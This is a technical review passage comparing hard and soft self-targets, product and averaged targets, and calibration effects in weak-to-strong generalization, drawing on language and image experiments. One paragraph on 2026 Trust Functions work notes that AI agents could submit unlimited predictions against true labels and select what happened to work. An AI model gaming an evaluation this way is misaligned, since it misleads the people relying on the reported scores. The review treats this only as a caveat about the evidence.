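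Dividing all the trained student's logits by one constant can reduce overconfidence without changing any answer, but it can't fully undo this distortion. With the hard target at α = ½, a weak label of 0.7 leads to a prediction of 0.85, and one of 0.9 leads to 0.95. Restoring the original probabilities would require dividing the logits by 2.0 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Choosing a compromise divisor would also require true labels.

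Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far the student's calibration can differ from the supervisor's. They use expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For yes-or-no tasks, their result is

|student's calibration error − supervisor's calibration error| ≤ √(1 − e^(−d))

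where d is the average KL divergence from the supervisor's predictions to the student's. An own target that preserves disagreements keeps d larger, so it allows the student's calibration to differ more, for better or worse. The limit is loose. If d is only 0.05, the calibration errors can differ by 0.22. One of the supervisors in the paper's experiments had a calibration error of 0.049, so its student's could be anywhere from zero to 0.27.

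Those experiments trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise harmless responses, using weak labels alone. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. Longer training brought the students' accuracy and calibration closer to their supervisors', so their calibration improved while their accuracy fell. If adding the student's own predictions as a target reduces imitation, it may therefore make calibration somewhat worse even before those predictions are sharpened, though the experiments did not include such a target.

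Rusak and colleagues found that an image model's calibration error rose from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points after it adapted to corrupted photographs by self-training without labels, and to 18.7 points on the most heavily corrupted ones. They report exactly the same figures for hard targets and for entropy minimisation, down to the standard deviations. This may be a copying error, so the results support the general claim that self-training worsens calibration but can't show which method worsens it more.

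Soft labels can improve calibration when the softness carries information. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected about six human judgements per image for a set of digit images. They trained small networks on either the spread of those judgements or the majority answer alone, so the most likely class was the same in both cases. The soft labels gave better calibration, especially on images that people disagreed about. But that uncertainty came from outside the model, whereas a student's own soft label of 0.7 only repeats its existing prediction.

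## Should the two models' probabilities be averaged or multiplied?

A soft target with a stop-gradient changes the student only if it differs from the student's current prediction. One way to maintain a difference is to save the student's predictions after a first round of training and use them as fixed targets in a second. When label errors are random, averaging the saved predictions with the labels can help a lot, though multiplying the probabilities should work better in theory. In weak-to-strong training, however, a target made by multiplying the probabilities did worse than the hard target.

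### Averaging with saved predictions

Distillation-style blending trains a model on the given labels, saves its probability for every training example, and then trains a fresh copy on a mixture of the labels and the saved probabilities. With a label of 0.3, a saved prediction of 0.9 and a blend weight of ½, the target stays at 0.60 throughout the second round, so a student that can fit the example still predicts "yes". Rounding the saved prediction to 0 or 1 before blending changes little here, but it matters more when that prediction is near 0.5. With a saved prediction of 0.55 and a label of 0.1, the soft blend is 0.33, a "no" like the label, while the hard blend is 0.55, which keeps the student's "yes".

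In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) studied how much weight to give the saved predictions when a model retrains on its own soft predictions. They began with linear regression, where each label is the true value plus random noise and a penalty on large coefficients shrinks what the model learns. The saved predictions are a shrunken version of the labels, with less signal but also less noise, and retraining on them shrinks both again.

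A case with one feature shows the trade-off. Suppose the penalty halves the learned coefficient. Retraining with blend weight α multiplies it by a further 1 − α/2, so it falls to a quarter of its unpenalised value at α = 1. Let v be the noise variance of the unpenalised coefficient, divided by the square of the true coefficient. In this case the formula of Das and Sanghavi for the best blend weight reduces to

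best α = 2(v − 1) / (v + 1)

The best weight α is 0 at v = 1, 1 at v = 3 and 1.5 at v = 7. They prove that it always rises with the noise and exceeds 1 when the noise is large enough. The label's share, 1 − α, is then negative, so the model trains against its labels, which they call "anti-learning". For the example above, α = 1.5 gives a target of 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.2. No probability can exceed 1, so only the penalty on large model weights stops the logit from growing without limit.

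With several features, retraining shrinks the fit most along the directions where the data vary least. It can therefore beat the best single penalty, provided the true signal lies mostly in the directions where the data vary most. In other cases, a well-chosen penalty does just as well without retraining.

The same pattern appeared in image classification with cross-entropy. Das and Sanghavi mislabeled half of the training images, then trained only a final layer on top of frozen image networks. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, retraining raised test accuracy by 5.2 percentage points at a weight of α = 0.5, 8.5 at α = 1, 10.0 at α = 1.5 and 8.6 at α = 2. With a different network, α = 3.5 worked best of the values they tried. The best α was above 1 in all six of their main comparisons, although in one of them α = 1 did practically as well. When every label was correct, retraining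 at α = 1 lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.37 points on all three datasets they tested.

Some of these experiments confined the errors to similar classes, or to classes that the network often confused. Even then, the mislabeled images were picked at random, whereas a student can learn to predict a weak supervisor's errors. That may be why EleutherAI found no consistent gain when it trained fresh students only on a trained student's predictions.

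One of Das and Sanghavi's proofs describes a case where only soft predictions can help, though they did not compare soft predictions with hard ones. The task is a yes-or-no one in which examples of the same class resemble each other and those of different classes do not. For a range of error rates, the first model gets every correctly labelled example right and every wrongly labelled one wrong. With one setting of the penalty and 40% of labels flipped, it is right 60% of the time, but a copy trained only on its soft predictions is right every time. On the wrongly labelled examples, the first model gives the wrong answer a probability between 0.5 and 1, and the second round of training brings that probability below 0.5. Rounding the first model's predictions would restore the original labels, including the errors, so the copy would learn nothing new.

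### Why the best target for random errors adds log-odds

Javanmard and colleagues derive their rule for adding log-odds in a simple case where the examples form two normally distributed clusters, one for "yes" and one for "no". Each label is wrong with the same probability f, independently of everything else about the example. The model gives each example a score u, which is normally distributed around +a if the true answer is "yes" and around −a if it is "no", with variance v in both cases.

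Bayes' rule gives the odds of a true "yes" in four steps:

1. Start with how common "yes" is. If its share is π, the odds are π / (1 − π).
2. Add the label. A label of "yes" is (1 − f) / f times as likely when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no", so it multiplies the odds by that factor. A label of "no" divides them by it.
3. Add the score. The ratio of the two normal densities at u is e^(2au/v), which also multiplies the odds.
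4. Take logarithms, which turns the multiplications into additions.

The result is

log-odds of "yes" = ln(π / (1 − π)) ± ln((1 − f) / f) + 2au/v

with a plus sign for a label of "yes" and a minus sign for "no". Converting these log-odds back into a probability q gives the best target. It is soft, because q is strictly between 0 and 1, and multiplicative, because adding log-odds multiplies odds.

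In this linear model, training on q itself works better than training on the answer that q favours. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, the soft target is 2q − 1. The error after retraining depends on how strongly the targets correlate with the true answers, relative to the targets' overall size. Javanmard and colleagues prove that 2q − 1 maximises this ratio. Suppose that, given the evidence, the likelier answer has a 99% probability on half of the examples and a 55% probability on the other half. The square of the ratio is then 0.49 for the soft target and 0.29 for the hard one (leaving out a constant that is the same for both). The hard target does worse because it gives the 55% examples the same weight as the 99% examples.

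If the student's probability is 0.9 and the weak label is 0.3, their average is 0.60. Their normalized product is 0.79, which is closer to the prediction of the student, the more confident model.

Multiplying two models' probabilities can give a more confident prediction than either model made, which averaging cannot do. For example, if both models give "yes" a probability of 0.7, the average is 0.70, but the product is 0.84 after rescaling so that "yes" and "no" sum to 1. The product is right if the models drew on separate evidence, since two independent reasons to believe something justify more confidence than one. If they relied on the same evidence, the second prediction adds no information and 0.70 is right.

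The same rule applies, under the same condition, to panels of judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which estimates true answers from the verdicts of several language models, proves that the best way to combine yes-or-no verdicts is to add them up, weighting each by the log-odds of the judge's accuracy. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that guesses at random gets 0. The proof assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent given the true answer.

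Multiplying the two models' probabilities can also count an answer's rarity twice, because each model has usually taken it into account already. Suppose only 10% of answers are "yes", and both models, knowing nothing else about an example, give "yes" a probability of 0.1. The product is 0.01, although neither model has any evidence against "yes". Subtracting the log-odds of the class share once from the sum of the models' log-odds corrects this. The correction is zero on balanced data, so omitting it can't explain the poor results in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, which used balanced language datasets.

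### The log-odds target on real images

To apply the formula, Javanmard and colleagues trained a final layer on top of a frozen image network. They fitted a normal distribution to the layer's logits for each class and used the two distributions in place of the idealised distributions of scores. This recalibrates the model by replacing its confidence with an estimate of how much evidence each logit provides. The formula also needs the error rate f, which they knew because they had flipped the labels themselves.

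One task was to distinguish photographs of pho from those of ramen. The table compares test accuracy after ten rounds of retraining with test accuracy from consensus retraining, which uses only examples whose label matches the model's rounded prediction.

| Labels flipped | First model | Consensus retraining | Log-odds target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 58.1% | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| 40% | 67.5% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
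| 35% | 73.2% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 79.5% | 87.3% | 85.4% |

On chest X-rays with 45% of labels flipped, the log-odds target raised accuracy from 64.6% to 71.4%, and consensus retraining raised it to 70.0%. The 1.4-point difference between the two methods is smaller than the spread between the only three runs. The log-odds target also needed several rounds. After one round on the food photographs with 45% of labels flipped, it reached only 60.5%, compared with 63.6% for consensus retraining.

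These results support soft targets more than multiplication. At an error rate of 45%, a label contributes only 0.20 to the log-odds, so the target is almost entirely the model's own recalibrated soft prediction. Retraining on the model's rounded predictions alone reached 62.6% in the same test, 14 points less than the log-odds target, and most of that gap probably comes from rounding. At an error rate of 30%, where a label contributes 0.85 and the multiplication matters more, the log-odds target did worse than consensus retraining. Javanmard and colleagues point out that real data may not follow their model, and that their formula may not be the best in that case. They did not test a weighted average, so the experiments can't show whether multiplying is better than averaging.

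Javanmard and colleagues prove that retraining improves a poor first model but can make a good one worse, even with the theoretically best target.

### What a product target does to a weak-to-strong student

Burns and colleagues tried a product target in preliminary experiments. It consistently beat training on weak labels alone on two language tasks, but it performed poorly compared with their confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not improve the results. They had not fully tuned these methods, so better settings might narrow the gap. Because the product target for each example does not depend on the rest of its batch, they thought the method could perhaps be adapted to tasks where the model writes text.

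Burns and colleagues' published code raises each model's probabilities to a power before multiplying them, and applies a stop-gradient to the resulting target. Both powers are 1 by default, which gives the plain product. Setting both to ½ gives the geometric mean, which averages the log-odds instead of adding them. The target changes at every step because it depends on the student's current prediction. The next table shows the target for a weak label of 0.3 as the student's prediction falls.

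| Student's current prediction | Product | Geometric mean | Plain average, α = ½ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The product is below the student's prediction in every row. Its logit is the student's logit minus 0.85, so however far the student has moved, the target still favours "no" more than the student does. A student that can fit this example separately from the others therefore drifts toward a fully confident "no". The geometric mean stops moving the student once its prediction reaches 0.3, where training on the weak label alone would leave it. It is also very close to the plain average, whose only effect is to slow learning when the student's part comes from its current prediction. A large benefit from the geometric mean would therefore have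 been surprising.

One likely reason the product beat ordinary training is that it changes the student's predictions more slowly. At a prediction of 0.9, the product pushes the student down with a strength of 0.11, compared with 0.60 for the weak label alone. If the student has become confident by learning from other examples, its answer may not change in only two passes through the data. A hard target with a blend weight of ½ or more does not depend on training ending in time, because it makes the student's answer a stable point.

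A higher power on the student's probabilities would also allow the student to keep disagreeing with the supervisor. If the student's power is 2 and the supervisor's is 1, the target's logit is twice the student's logit plus the supervisor's. With a weak label of 0.3, a student above 0.70 then moves toward a confident "yes" and one below 0.70 toward a confident "no". With a weak label of 0.1, the dividing line is 0.90. The more confident model prevails, so a confident supervisor can correct a hesitant student, which the hard target does not allow at these blend weights. The code allows this setting, but the only variant Burns and colleagues name is the geometric mean.

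### Why theory and experiment disagree

Burns and colleagues did not investigate why multiplying the probabilities worked less well than the confidence loss. The explanations below are inferences from the mathematics, and no experiment has distinguished between them.

The theory assumes that the weak supervisor's errors are random, but they are not. Take a group of examples whose true answer is "yes", where the supervisor gives 70% of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 30% a probability of 0.1. If the errors are random and the student can't tell the examples apart, training on the product settles at 0.75 for the whole group, and the student stays right. But if the student can recognise the 30% by some feature, it can treat them as a separate group, and the product then drives it toward a confident "no" on all of them. A confident mistake by the supervisor can also change the answer in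 a single step. With a student at 0.9 and a weak label of 0.05, the product is 0.32, while the hard blend at α = ½ is 0.53 and still favours "yes".

The product also counts the weak label more than once. Bayes' rule justifies multiplying only if the student's prediction is separate evidence, but a student in training has already learned from the weak labels. Suppose its pretrained knowledge alone supports 0.9 and the weak label of 0.3 is independent evidence. The correct combination is 0.79. If the student learns that value and the program combines it with the same label again each round, the target falls to 0.62, then 0.41, then 0.23, because by the fourth round the label has been counted four times.

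Javanmard and colleagues handle this problem in their theory by adding correction terms to the algorithm. One term subtracts from each example's new score a multiple of its target from the previous round. The multiple is the number of features divided by the number of examples, or 0.8 in a simulation with 800 features and 1,000 examples. With these corrections, retraining on the same data behaves as if every round used fresh data. Anti-learning may work for a related reason, since a negative weight on the label also removes some of the label's influence on the saved prediction. The product target in weak-to-strong training has no such correction.

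Removing the effect of an example's own label on its score would probably not be enough with a weak supervisor, because a student can learn the supervisor's mistaken rule from other examples and apply it to this one. Saving the strong model's predictions before it sees any weak labels would avoid both kinds of double counting, but the model would not yet have learned which task is meant.

Double counting seems the most likely of these explanations to matter, because it follows directly from recomputing the product at every step and would do harm even if the supervisor's errors were random from one example to the next. It would be worst for students that can fit individual labels closely.

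Poor calibration is a weaker explanation. Log-odds magnify overconfidence. If a student assigns its answers a probability of 0.99 but is right only 90% of the time, its product with a weak label of 0.1 is 0.92, when the evidence supports 0.50. The average at α = ½ moves only from 0.50 to 0.55. But overconfidence makes the product keep the student's answers, much as the successful hard target does, so it would not obviously have put the product at a disadvantage. Underconfidence would have, because a student near 0.5 contributes almost nothing to a product, even if its pretrained knowledge would support a firm answer, and the target is then little more than the weak label.

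## Which own target has worked better in language models?

In language models, the hard target has a better record than the entropy penalty, which is what a soft target becomes without a stop-gradient. The evidence is limited, because only Burns and colleagues and EleutherAI appear to have compared the two directly. Neither found the penalty better. Most later studies kept the student's own target hard and changed something else, usually the loss on the weak labels.

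### Penalties for staying near 0.5

Burns and colleagues tried two losses that reward the student for moving its prediction away from 0.5. One was the entropy penalty. The other was a squared penalty, −(p − 0.5)², which is lowest when p is 0 or 1. (Their printed formula for the entropy loss has the opposite sign, which would push predictions toward 0.5. This is presumably a misprint, since they describe the loss as doing the reverse.)

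The squared penalty pushes the student's logit by 2(p − 0.5) · p(1 − p), before multiplying by the blend weight α. At a prediction of 0.7, that push is 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the entropy penalty and 0.30 for a hard target. The squared penalty therefore needs a larger α to keep the student's answer when it disagrees with the weak label. Suppose the student predicts 0.7, the weak label is 0.3, and the student can fit this example separately from the others. The student keeps its "yes" when α is above 0.29 with the hard target, 0.69 with the entropy penalty and 0.83 with the squared penalty.

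Both penalties helped in early experiments with linear probes, where Burns and colleagues froze the models and trained only a new output layer. When they fine-tuned whole models, the penalties generally did worse than the confidence loss. They published no figures for this comparison, and they had not fully tuned the penalties. The confidence loss also balances the classes in each batch, so it differs from the penalties in more than rounding. But balancing had little effect in most of their settings, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

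It is unclear why the penalties did better with probes. One possibility is that a probe has too few weights to fit individual labels, so it learns something closer to the average weak label for a group of similar examples. If that average favours the right answer, any increase in certainty moves the probe's prediction toward that answer. A fully fine-tuned student can more easily distinguish the examples the supervisor gets wrong, and on those the entropy penalty needs a high α to outweigh the weak label.

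### EleutherAI's comparison on 21 datasets

EleutherAI ran the most systematic comparison. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and trained the student, Llama 3 8B, for three epochs with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The write-up is undated, but it can't be older than April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.

On 16 of 21 datasets, adding the hard target with α = ½ beat training on weak labels alone. A one-sided paired t-test, which checks for a positive average effect, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. Neither p-value is below the usual 0.05 threshold.

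The number of wins alone looks more favourable to the hard target. If the two loss functions were equally good, it would win 16 or more of 21 independent comparisons only 1.3% of the time. The two published tests are less favourable because they also depend on the size of the differences, and the hard target tended to help a little on most datasets and do more harm on a few. The Wilcoxon result implies that the five datasets where it did worse had an average rank of about 15, where 1 is the smallest difference and 21 the largest.

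EleutherAI found no convincing gain from the entropy penalty. It concluded that, of all the changes it tried, only the hard target showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. This is the cleanest available comparison of the two forms, because the models, the data and the loss on the weak labels stayed the same. But EleutherAI tested the hard target against training on weak labels alone and reported no test against the entropy penalty, so the difference between the two may be due to chance.

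The choice of metric may also have hidden part of the hard target's benefit. EleutherAI measured ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Because ROC AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, it doesn't fall when a student's predictions are all too high. Balancing the hard targets within each batch can correct this bias, but the improvement would show up only in a metric like accuracy, which Burns and colleagues used. Model size may also explain the small effect, since EleutherAI estimated that the confidence loss had done little for Burns and colleagues at comparable sizes.

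EleutherAI also tested a confidence-window loss, which trains on the weak label only if the student is still unsure, but it brought no convincing gain either. The window extends on each side of 0.5 by the weak labels' median distance from 0.5. If that median is 0.3, the window runs from 0.2 to 0.8. A student at 0.7 then learns from the weak label as usual, while a student at 0.9 learns nothing from that example. This is the same as a plain soft target with a stop-gradient and a blend weight of 1 outside the window and 0 inside it. The loss leaves a confident disagreement alone but doesn't reinforce it, so if training on other examples pulls the prediction below 0.8, the student starts learning from the weak label.

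EleutherAI also relabelled the training data with a trained student's predictions, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. EleutherAI reasoned that even a copy that imitated its labels perfectly would do no worse than the student that made them. Neither round improved performance consistently. The students' loss already included the hard target by default, so the experiment tested adding saved predictions to a hard target rather than replacing it with them.

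The student's contribution can also come from its activations before any fine-tuning. EleutherAI fitted two classifiers to the activations in the middle layer of Llama 3. One predicted each example's label from the weak labels of the 50 examples with the most similar activations, and the other used logistic regression. Students trained on the classifiers' predictions did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong students on many datasets, though they occasionally did better. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, no own target could have helped much, and we can learn little from the similar results for different forms of target about how they would compare where there is more to gain.

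### Reversing the loss on the weak labels

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the loss on the weak labels but kept the student's own target hard. They trained GPT-2 models of four sizes to judge which of two chat responses was more harmless or more helpful, using 4,000 weakly labelled examples and three random seeds for each setting.

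Their reverse cross-entropy swaps the label and the prediction:

CE(p, w) = −p ln w − (1 − p) ln(1 − w)

The reversed loss's push on the student's logit is p(1 − p) times the weak label's logit, where p is the student's predicted probability. If the student is at 0.9 and the weak label is 0.3, the downward push is 0.08, compared with 0.60 from ordinary cross-entropy. The reversed loss therefore changes a confident student slowly even without an own target, although the student would still come to agree with the supervisor if trained for long enough.

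These experiments also contain an indirect test of the entropy penalty. Reverse cross-entropy can be split into two parts,

CE(p, w) = KL(p‖w) + H(p)

where KL(p‖w) is the reverse KL divergence and H(p) is the entropy of the student's prediction. Training with reverse cross-entropy is thus the same as training with reverse KL and an entropy penalty of equal weight. Yao and colleagues tested both losses. In the 12 settings with GPT-2 models, reverse KL always beat ordinary KL, while reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Ordinary KL and ordinary cross-entropy differ only by a constant, so they are effectively the same baseline. These counts ignore the size of the differences, but they give no sign that the entropy penalty helped.

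Yao and colleagues then added the hard target, with α = 0.2, on the harmlessness data. Adding it improved the students slightly, and students trained with reverse cross-entropy consistently beat those trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The experiment didn't include a soft own target, so it can't show whether rounding caused the improvement.

The low blend weight also limits what we can learn about hard targets from this result. At α = 0.2, the weak label outweighs the student's prediction on an example considered alone unless the label is close to 0.5. Reversing the loss hardly changes this, since the weak label a student's "yes" needs to prevail only rises from 0.375 to 0.378. Yao and colleagues chose the low weight because their batches had only 16 examples and they were concerned about random variation within a batch. This concern was reasonable because, with class balancing, even a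 student that ranks every example correctly gets the wrong own target on about 10% of examples in random batches of 16, compared with 7% in batches of 32.

The effect of a hard target depends on the loss used with it. At α = ½, no soft weak label can overturn the student's "yes" on a separate example under ordinary cross-entropy, but any weak label below 0.12 can under reverse cross-entropy. A very confident supervisor could then override the student, which may help or hurt depending on which model is right.

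### Are the different losses equivalent?

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, extended this work to a broader family of losses. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by applying a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio of their probabilities. For a yes-or-no task it is

D(p‖w) = w · f(p / w) + (1 − w) · f((1 − p) / (1 − w))

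Setting f(x) = −ln x gives the divergence behind ordinary cross-entropy, and f(x) = x ln x gives reverse KL. Other choices of f give measures such as the squared Hellinger distance, which has an upper limit and so is less sensitive to extreme disagreements.

They compared six divergences with ordinary cross-entropy on the same kinds of chat data, again with GPT-2 models. When they added the hard target with equal weight, reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of KL in both directions) gave slightly higher accuracy than cross-entropy in most settings. As in the reverse cross-entropy experiments, the student's own target was always hard.

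They also proved that minimising one divergence plus the hard-target loss gives the same minimum as minimising another divergence plus a transformed version of that loss. This limited equivalence applies to divergences whose f is strictly convex and differentiable, and the transformation can differ from one example to the next.

No single blend weight makes reverse KL equivalent to ordinary KL in both of the following examples. Suppose the loss on the weak label and the hard-target loss start with equal weight, and the student initially favours "yes". If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student settles at 0.65 with ordinary KL and 0.66 with reverse KL. Multiplying the hard-target loss by 0.95 brings the reverse KL result back to 0.65. If the weak label is 0.1, the student settles at 0.55 with ordinary KL, but reverse KL changes its answer to "no" unless the hard-target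 loss is increased. Multiplying that loss by 1.32 keeps the student at 0.55.

The choice of divergence can still matter in practice despite the theorem. Yao and colleagues note that their proof assumes the best possible transformation, and that tuning α for each divergence may be difficult.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a hard target to a soft one. With a threshold of 0.5, the hard-target loss is −ln c, where c is the probability the student gives its favoured answer. Entropy depends on c alone too, so an entropy penalty is itself a transformed hard-target loss:

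| Probability of the favoured answer | Hard-target loss | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Both columns fall as the student becomes more confident, but the hard-target loss falls fastest near 0.5, where the entropy is almost flat. That difference determines whether a student with confidence near 0.5 keeps its answer. The theorem allows the hard-target loss to be transformed, so it can't be used to decide which version a developer should use.

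### The hard target as a baseline

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has the clearest published figures for the hard target on open models. Its experiments trained Qwen-14B on weak labels from either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B for science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and reading questions that require common sense (CosmosQA). The table gives test accuracy in percent and includes the product target.

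| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Weak labels alone | Hard target | Product target | Selective method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
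| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The hard target beat weak labels alone in four of the six settings, practically tied in one and lost in one. Its average gain was 0.8 percentage points, the same as the product target's. Burns and colleagues had found the product clearly worse than their confidence loss in preliminary experiments, so these results weaken the case against the product target. But *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives no error bars. With 1,000 test questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is larger than the gap between the hard and product targets in five of the six settings.

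On BoolQ with GPT-2 labels, both targets did worse than weak labels alone, the hard target by 3.7 points and the product target by 4.9. The product target doesn't round the student's prediction, so rounding can't be the only cause of the failure. Both methods feed the student's current prediction back into its training, which does harm if that prediction is often wrong.

The same experiments tested a loss that other researchers had designed for image models, which sets the weight of the student's contribution separately for each example. It did worse than weak labels alone in four of the six settings, including all three with GPT-2 as the supervisor. Adapting the weight therefore does not by itself improve results.

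The selective method did best in all six settings. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the strong model can answer a question correctly. When this probability is above 0.8, the student trains on the strong model's own answer instead of the weak label, which amounts to a hard target with a blend weight of 1. Otherwise, the student trains on the weak label, smoothed slightly by averaging it with the labels of similar questions.

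In tests with Qwen-1.8B labels, removing the selection of questions the model knows lowered the score by 0.7 points on SciQ, 1.1 on BoolQ and 2.5 on CosmosQA. Removing the averaging lowered it by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7 points. This suggests that the choice of examples on which the student learns from its own predictions matters a good deal. But the classifier needs true labels from another dataset, which no other method in the table uses, and the experiments did not include soft versions of the strong model's answers. The advantage over the confidence loss is therefore not evidence that hard targets work better than soft ones.

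### Methods from 2026

More recent work has moved further from a simple choice between hard and soft targets. *Trust Functions* (2026) concentrates on learning when to trust the weak supervisor, which is closer to the selective method than to a fixed blend. Wen and colleagues hand-tuned four baselines, including training on all the weak labels and training on only the confident ones, but none used the student's own predictions as hard or soft targets.

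Two of the methods their AI agents found do use the student's predictions in graded form. The method that multiplies the two models' evidence reached a PGR of 0.78. It also adjusts the temperature for each example, sharpening the combined label where the evidence is strong and leaving it soft where the evidence is uncertain.

Another method, which reached a PGR of 0.62, splits the training data into parts and labels each part with a student trained on the others. This prevents an example's own weak label from influencing the prediction that replaces it. The method then keeps the predictions for the 60% of examples whose training loss falls most and moves the other predictions toward 0.5.

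The difference between 0.78 and 0.62 is not reliable evidence about the form of the target, because the two methods differ in almost every other respect too. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked for scoring against true labels, so they could select whatever happened to work on that dataset. Wen and colleagues remark that modelling the probability that each label is correct may work less well than simple self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own predictions. A fair test would keep one of these methods fixed and change only the sharpness of its targets.

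## Which own target has worked better in image models?

In image models, hard targets have done better than soft ones when made from the model's current predictions, but soft targets have often done better when made from the saved predictions of a separately trained model. Most of this evidence comes from work on noisy or missing labels. Weak-to-strong experiments on images have mainly used hard targets and varied their weight.

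### Current predictions and noisy labels

Reed and colleagues compared hard and soft targets on four image tasks. On handwritten digits, they corrupted a share of the labels by a fixed scheme, so a mislabelled 3, for example, always received the same wrong digit. The hard target raised accuracy considerably. The soft target helped somewhat when many labels were wrong, but overall was only slightly better than training on the labels alone.

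The best blend weights were 0.2 for the hard target and 0.05 for the soft one. At 0.05, a soft target has almost no influence. In a yes-or-no task, it would add at most 0.011 to the gradient on the logit, even if gradients passed through the target, while a hard target weighted at 0.2 can add 0.1. Reed and colleagues chose the weights by results, so a larger weight on the soft target presumably did no better.

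Even at a weight of 0.2, a hard target is too weak to preserve the network's disagreement with a hard label when the example is considered alone. The network must have avoided fitting the wrong labels by learning what similar images had in common, with the hard target reinforcing that pattern. Reed and colleagues also helped the network by first training it on the noisy labels in the ordinary way, so its predictions were already informative when they entered the target.

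They published exact figures for both forms on two other tasks. The first was recognising seven emotions in photographs of faces, where people often disagree about the right label. The second was finding people in images, using training data that marked only some of them. The measure for the second task was average precision, which is high if a detector finds most of the people with few false alarms.

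| Task | Labels alone | Soft target | Hard target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotions, accuracy | 85.3% | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Finding people, average precision | 30.9% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

The hard target did better both times, but by small margins. Only 4,178 of the face images had emotion labels. Even if all of them had been used for testing, an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the hard target's 1.2-point lead over the soft target could be partly luck.

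In the task of finding people, the choice between hard and soft targets mattered far less than having some protection from missing labels. The training data treated unmarked people as background, so the loss penalized the network for correctly finding them. An older method left the network's four most confident locations out of the loss and reached 44.1%, a gain of 13.2 points. Leaving a location out has the same effect on training as a plain soft target with a stop-gradient and a blend weight of 1. The hard target, which also pushed the network toward its own answers, gained only slightly more, at 13.7 points.

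The soft target gained 12.7 points, which suggests that Reed and colleagues let the gradient pass through it. With a stop-gradient and the same blend weight everywhere, the soft target would only have slowed training.

The last task was to detect objects from 200 categories. Reed and colleagues found that the hard target worked better than the soft one, but gave figures only for the hard one. It raised mean average precision from 39.8% to 40.3%, mostly by improving the network that proposes where objects might be.

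### Saved predictions favour soft targets

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, then used the finished model to label a much larger set of other images. A student at least as large as the teacher then learned from both sets. Hard and soft labels both worked well, but soft labels worked slightly better on images unlike those in ImageNet.

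Xie and colleagues sorted the unlabelled images by the teacher's confidence and trained a separate student on 1.3 million images from each confidence band, along with the labelled images. Both hard and soft labels led to significant improvements on images the teacher was confident about. On images it was unsure about, hard labels could reduce the student's accuracy, while soft labels did not. Many of these images probably belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. A hard label treats the teacher's most likely class as certain, even if the teacher gives it a probability of only 0.08. With a larger teacher, however, hard labels did as well as soft ones or slightly better, so the researchers suggest choosing case by case.

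They also faced the problem that makes a current soft target useless with a stop-gradient. Once a student matches its teacher exactly, it has nothing more to learn from the teacher's soft labels. They therefore made the student's job harder. The teacher labelled clean images, while the student saw distorted versions and had random parts of its network switched off during training. Training this way with 130 million unlabelled images raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1%. Without the distortions and switching-off on the unlabelled images, accuracy reached only 84.3%.

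The same approach could, in principle, make a soft own target work in weak-to-strong training. The student's prediction on a clean image would be the target for a distorted copy. The prediction on the copy would then differ from the target, so the student's contribution would not cancel out, even with a stop-gradient. However, this would teach the student to give the same answer to both versions, and would not help it maintain a disagreement with the weak supervisor on the clean image.

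In *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues compared hard and soft teacher labels on three smaller datasets. Each teacher learned from a limited number of true labels, then labelled the remaining images for a new student. The table shows percent test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | True labels | Teacher | Student, hard labels | Student, soft labels |
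| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (digits) | 1,000 | 75.7 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4,000 | 83.7 | 85.2 | 86.9 |
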